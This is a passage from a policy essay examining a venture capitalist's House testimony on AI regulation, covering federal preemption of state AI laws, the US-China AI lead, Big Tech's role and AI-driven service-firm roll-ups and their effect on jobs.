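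Kak, Castor and Kim Schrier wanted federal protections first. Castor cited a letter from 40 state attorneys general, who said they had acted because Congress had not. Kak said the moratorium would sweep away state rules in return for a promise from Congress, whose record did not inspire confidence. Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician, told Republicans to pass the essential protections and then deal with preemption. She said that in AI three months is a long time and ten years "an infinity". Bhargava's own figures support her, since a ten-year pause would cover 20 to 40 rounds of change if models change every three to six months.

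Obernolte replied that the moratorium would itself make Congress act. He said nobody wanted it to last ten years, that he would love to see it last only months, and that it was meant to motivate everyone to negotiate. But it might not have motivated everyone, because consumer groups would have wanted federal rules urgently while companies, which would already have had relief, could have waited. Trahan agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but she opposed the moratorium because it gave Congress another reason not to hurry.

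The Internet Tax Freedom Act, the precedent Thierer cited, does little to help Obernolte. In 1998 Congress enacted that moratorium for three years, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The comparison isn't exact, since few people expected a federal internet tax to follow, but it shows how easily a temporary ban on state action can last.

Members of Congress eventually negotiated without a moratorium. Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had persuaded her.

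### What has happened to preemption since the hearing?

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that tally suggests, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, also voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter pause collapsed. But the proposal had lost support even among companies it would have helped. Anthropic, a General Catalyst investment, opposed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a *New York Times* essay that June that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for such a fast-moving technology. He asked instead for a federal transparency standard, which is close to the rule Bhargava described to Lee.

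Neither side gave up. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* complained that the country had chosen "fragmentation over coherence". Three weeks after the vote, the groups that signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) told President Trump that no version of a moratorium was acceptable.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state statute, an objection EPIC raised, according to Broadband Breakfast.

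The order has nevertheless had effects. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April, two weeks after the company filed it, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled on the two suits, so neither set a precedent. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

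The order also told officials to draft recommendations for Congress, and the White House published them on 20 March 2026. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the recommendations ask Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. Engine's *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* notes that the recommendations came without legislative text.

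By then the dispute over when to preempt state laws had shifted towards the position that best fits Bhargava's testimony. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus, after the moratorium fight, that preemption should come only with a national framework. The consensus was not complete, since in January a coalition was still asking Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily while it worked on a framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

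The Great American AI Act combined the two. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would be harmful on balance as written, because courts would probably apply the preemption to far more than the state safety laws the bill would replace.

In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

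That last provision matters for Bhargava's argument because the bill would make compliance simpler for Anthropic but leave startups with differing state rules on automated decisions. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that worries about a patchwork of state laws are largely unfounded, because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. This is plausible for frontier models, where New York and Illinois have largely copied California, but much less plausible for automated decisions.

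As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption statute, and Democrats take control of the House in January. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Kak asked for much the same at the hearing. A startup would have to follow one national minimum, plus the stricter rules of any state that chose to go further.

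## What does Bhargava think keeps the United States ahead in AI?

In arguing for a national framework, Bhargava assumes that the United States leads in AI and could lose that lead. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican and the subcommittee's vice-chairman, asked whether the lead still existed. Bhargava said it did but was "not a major lead", because many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there". He counted four or five leading labs in the United States and generally two in China.

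Bhargava wrote in his prepared text that, with the right policies, the American playbook on AI "will always outpace the Chinese", but he left out "always" when he read the passage aloud.

### How big was the lead, and how big is it now?

Bhargava mentioned "most of the evaluations" of AI models but named none, and the percentage means little unless we know which evaluation was used. If the best American model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 70, the Chinese model's score is 87.5 percent of the American model's. On a harder test, the same models might score 40 and 10, which would lower the figure to 25 percent.

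Measurements published that spring mostly showed a smaller gap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The best American model scored 9.26 percent higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, but only 1.70 percent higher in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the American lead shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. It was still 8.1 points on MMMU, which combines text with images. Strong models score close together near the top of an easy test, so these figures probably understate the real difference, and Bhargava's estimate was a reasonable guess.

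Heather's figures made the lead look much larger. He told the subcommittee that in 2024 the United States had produced 40 state-of-the-art models, China 15 and Europe 3, and that US private AI investment was 12 times China's. But a country that builds fewer models can still build one that is nearly as good. Heather also said that China relies largely on public money, which a comparison of private investment leaves out.

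In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, although they lead among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "Not a major lead" is still a fair description.

Bhargava told Harshbarger that much Chinese innovation had copied American technology, some of which American labs had released openly. If he is right, every open release by an American lab also helps its competitors, whether AI rules come from the states or the federal government.

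### Did startups or Big Tech create the lead?

Bhargava told Fulcher that the United States was ahead in AI "thanks to our startups, not to Big Tech". His examples were OpenAI, which few people had heard of when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic. He said Anthropic "spun out of ChatGPT", though its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Kak had already disputed this account in her opening statement. She said the AI market had seemed open to challengers in 2022 but now consisted of Big Tech and a handful of companies that depended on it to survive. The largest companies own the computing power that AI needs, and they control how smaller firms reach customers. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit from demand for their cloud services whichever developer does best, because developers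 need ever more computing power, both to train larger models and to answer each user's query.

Bhargava's examples fit Kak's description fairly well. By the time of the hearing, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was its main cloud provider, and Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also sold the two startups' models to their own cloud customers. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also came from Big Tech. Google researchers published it in 2017, and Bhargava credited Google with it at the hearing.

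OpenAI and Anthropic's dependence on Big Tech does not mean that Big Tech controls them, though. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, points out that the two companies lead in AI models, where they compete with Google and Meta. They would be unlikely to outperform Big Tech if they were merely its dependants. OpenAI was also finding other suppliers by then, through the Stargate data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank.

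The evidence supports a more modest claim than Bhargava's. Google had the research and the money but let a startup release the product that made the technology famous. Startups took the risk, and Big Tech paid for much of what followed. Seven weeks after the hearing, Bhargava told Nathan Labenz in *The Revolution in Services*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the seven largest American technology companies had spent $150 billion on AI research and equipment in their last fiscal year and would spend nearly $250 billion in the current one.

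OpenAI and Anthropic have since become large enough to draw the same complaint that Kak made about Big Tech. Ramzanali (2026) says in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that model providers are now gatekeepers themselves, and asks Congress to stop them from favoring some startups that build on their models over others. A founder who builds on these models might gain more from a rule requiring equal treatment than from preemption of state AI laws, but Bhargava has not asked for such a rule.

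He does not seem to think founders need it. Labenz asked whether the labs might keep their best models for their own products, which would hurt every company that builds on them. Bhargava put the odds that all of them would do so at "sub 3%", because there were seven or eight good providers and customers could always use DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. His portfolio companies could therefore turn to the Chinese models he described to Congress as a threat if American suppliers withheld theirs. The leading labs now have stronger models than the ones they release, so part of what Labenz feared has happened, but everyone building an AI product still has a choice of good models.

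### Universities, immigrants and data centres

Bhargava gave other reasons for the US lead that have little to do with state AI laws. He told Harshbarger that universities and startups were the advantage China "is unable to replicate". He told Trahan that General Catalyst started in Cambridge because Harvard and MIT were down the street. He asked for more university funding and public research money. Kak, not Bhargava, raised the funding cuts then under way, telling members that the National Institutes of Health faced a $4 billion reduction while AI executives were promising to cure cancer.

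China may be better at replicating this advantage than Bhargava suggested. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

Bhargava said that immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. He named no source, but the number matches the American Immigration Council's *New American Fortune 500 in 2024* (2024), which counts 230 such companies. Immigrants founded or co-founded 108 of them, about 22 percent of the Fortune 500, and children of immigrants founded or co-founded the rest.

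The count's update, American Immigration Council's *Nearly Half of Fortune 500 Companies in 2025 Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), also includes companies as old as Levi Strauss, which dates from 1853, and it includes General Electric because Thomas Edison's father was born in Nova Scotia. *The Myth of the Immigrant-Founded Fortune 500 Companies*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, objects that hardly any of the firms had only immigrant founders. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it matters less to Bhargava's point, since a company with even one immigrant founder might not exist without that person.

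The main weakness is that a list of big companies from every industry is weak evidence about AI. Nvidia, whose co-founder Jensen Huang was born in Taiwan, would have been a more relevant example. The National Foundation for American Policy's 2023 finding that immigrants had founded or co-founded nearly two-thirds of the top American AI companies would also have been more relevant.

Bhargava treated infrastructure as necessary, but not as what sets the United States apart. When Harshbarger asked about Stargate, he said the United States had to "match" China in infrastructure and spending, and that its people were the "secret sauce". "Match" is an odd word if Heather's investment figures are right. Harshbarger had also asked why DeepSeek's smaller models did not prove that computing power no longer mattered, and Bhargava did not really answer. A good answer would have been that a cheaper method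 also lets the company with the most computing power do more.

### Why does Europe have no Google?

Trahan disputed the idea that America must choose between regulation and innovation. She argued that research funding, founder-friendly immigration and lenient bankruptcy law contribute more to the American advantage than light regulation does, and that it was "false and disingenuous" to blame Europe's rules for its shortage of large technology firms. The hearing record includes a 2024 article by the law professor Anu Bradford, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, which makes much the same case.

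Bhargava mostly agreed. He said that Europe had fragmented markets and 24 official languages, and that the cause was "not an either/or". He accepted that "a plethora of factors" had held Europe back, but still thought regulation was one of them, and offered his story about the slow audits as evidence. His view differed somewhat from that of Guthrie, who said that the European and American economies had been about the same size in 2008, that the American one was now about 75 percent bigger, and that privacy law was a big part of the reason.

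If regulation is only one cause among several, Europe's record cannot show how much damage a given American rule would do. Nobody at the hearing tried to separate the effects. But the concession does help another part of Bhargava's case. If fragmentation kept European companies small, that favors having one set of rules across a large market, even if those rules are fairly strict. Heather made a related point when he said that the EU exists partly to stop its members from creating a patchwork of rules.

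### What follows if models change every three to six months?

When Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe's approach, Bhargava said that a company even months behind was behind "in a pretty large way". He gave Kean the examples of Google's Deep Research, OpenAI's reasoning models and new models from Anthropic, which all appeared within about half a year.

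The pace had not been steady. Bhargava told The Cognitive Revolution that models seemed to be "flatlining" in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. But the claim was broadly right, and progress since then has if anything been faster.

Bhargava concluded that rules should be light, because a year's delay makes a company miss two to four rounds of improvement. He also concluded that Congress should hurry, because companies and patients are already waiting for clear rules. Congress could do both by quickly passing a short law limited to the process rules he had proposed.

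Speed is a strong argument against licensing AI models but a weak one against requiring disclosure. Guthrie feared an agency like the Food and Drug Administration that would have to approve each algorithm before release, which could ruin a company whose product is out of date in six months. A duty to publish a model card delays a release by very little, and most of the state laws that Bhargava wanted Congress to replace do not require anyone's approval.

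### What is the lead for?

Bhargava told Kean that the contest with China extended to everything AI makes possible, including health care and transport. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, asked how anyone would earn back the enormous sums going into AI. Bhargava pointed to automation, saying that AI could already do 80 percent of bookkeeping, 50 percent of some call-centre work and 20 percent of advanced accounting, and that it might create $15 trillion to $20 trillion over the next few decades.

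He did not tell Bentz where the percentages came from. On the podcast he attributed the bookkeeping figure to Kick, a General Catalyst company, and a range of 50 to 70 percent for call centres to another, Crescendo. Both companies were reporting on their own products to their own investor. Their figures may be accurate for the tasks they chose to measure, but they are not estimates for a whole trade.

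They are also the basis of the AI-enabled roll-ups that Bhargava runs. In TechCrunch's *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*, Loizos (2025) reports that General Catalyst has set aside $1.5 billion for its Creation strategy. Bhargava's team screened 70 service trades and kept the 10 in which it thought AI could do at least 30 percent of the work. It dropped physical trades such as plumbing and firefighting. It also dropped advertising and public relations, where clients use several agencies at once and might leave at the first mistake.

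By the time of the podcast the firm had made eight of these bets, and it had helped to found five of the companies. Bhargava described how one develops:

1. General Catalyst brings together AI engineers and people who know the trade and have bought companies before.
2. The new company builds software, finds pilot customers and follows their staff to map how they spend each hour.
3. If AI can take over enough of those hours, General Catalyst pays for the purchase of a service firm, often one of the pilot customers. The owner might keep 30 percent of the value as shares in the roll-up.
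4. The firm keeps its prices and most of its routines, takes on more clients with the same staff, and uses the extra cash to buy other firms.

Bhargava aims to double a firm's revenue in three years while raising its costs by 20 percent. A firm with $10 million in revenue and $9 million in costs would then earn $20 million on costs of $10.8 million, and its profit margin would rise from 10 percent to 46 percent. If revenue grew by only 20 percent, the margin would stay at 10 percent, so the plan depends on new clients as much as on automation.

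It also needs the automation to work outside a demonstration. Loizos cites a survey of 1,150 full-time employees by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 40 percent said they had received "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance. Each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. Loizos sees this as a trap for roll-ups, because a firm that cuts staff has fewer people to catch the errors, but if it keeps them it may never reach the margins its investors expect.

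Bhargava replied to Loizos that the difficulty is the opportunity. If any company could transform itself by hiring consultants and signing a contract with OpenAI, it would not need General Catalyst. He has a point, and the models are much better now than the ones employees complained about in 2025. But he had told Labenz that automation is "not always a 100% smooth", which is why he wants industries where long contracts give him six months to a year to get it right. Customers who can't easily leave would bear some of the risk.

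### What happens to the jobs?

Bhargava says AI will automate tasks and free people for harder work. His roll-ups mostly avoid debt in their early purchases, so interest payments don't force them to cut staff. He also picks trades that are short of workers. He told Labenz that accounting firms turn clients away because too few young people want to be accountants, and that the country could use ten times as many nurses to make preventive calls and check on patients months after surgery. He expects some jobs to disappear, and thinks coding might be automated almost completely, but he expects a larger economy to create others.

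Labenz liked the strategy but doubted the numbers behind it, because few businesses want ten times more accounting, even at a lower price. He guessed that only 10 to 20 percent of local service firms would be worth buying and that the rest would lose their customers to the roll-ups. Bhargava thought a majority of the firms could take part.

A roll-up could keep its promise to its own staff and still put people out of work. If each of its accountants serves twice as many clients and total demand for accounting grows by a fifth, most of the new clients must come from other firms. The layoffs would then happen at companies General Catalyst doesn't own. Nursing supports Bhargava's argument much better because the unmet need is large, although someone would still have to pay for the calls.

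Bhargava had little to say about the wider dangers of AI. He said that whether AI might harm humanity was outside his expertise. He praised Anthropic's attention to safety, while noting that General Catalyst was a large investor in the company, and said that one purpose of his interviews was to push back on the "doomsday AI scenario".

Bhargava mainly discussed regulation as a reason that people would keep their jobs. He said many service trades are highly regulated, "so you can't just have an AI doctor even if it was ...". In the United States, states handle most licensing of doctors, lawyers and accountants. His forecast that professionals will keep working alongside AI therefore depends partly on state rules, which a broad enough federal preemption law could weaken.
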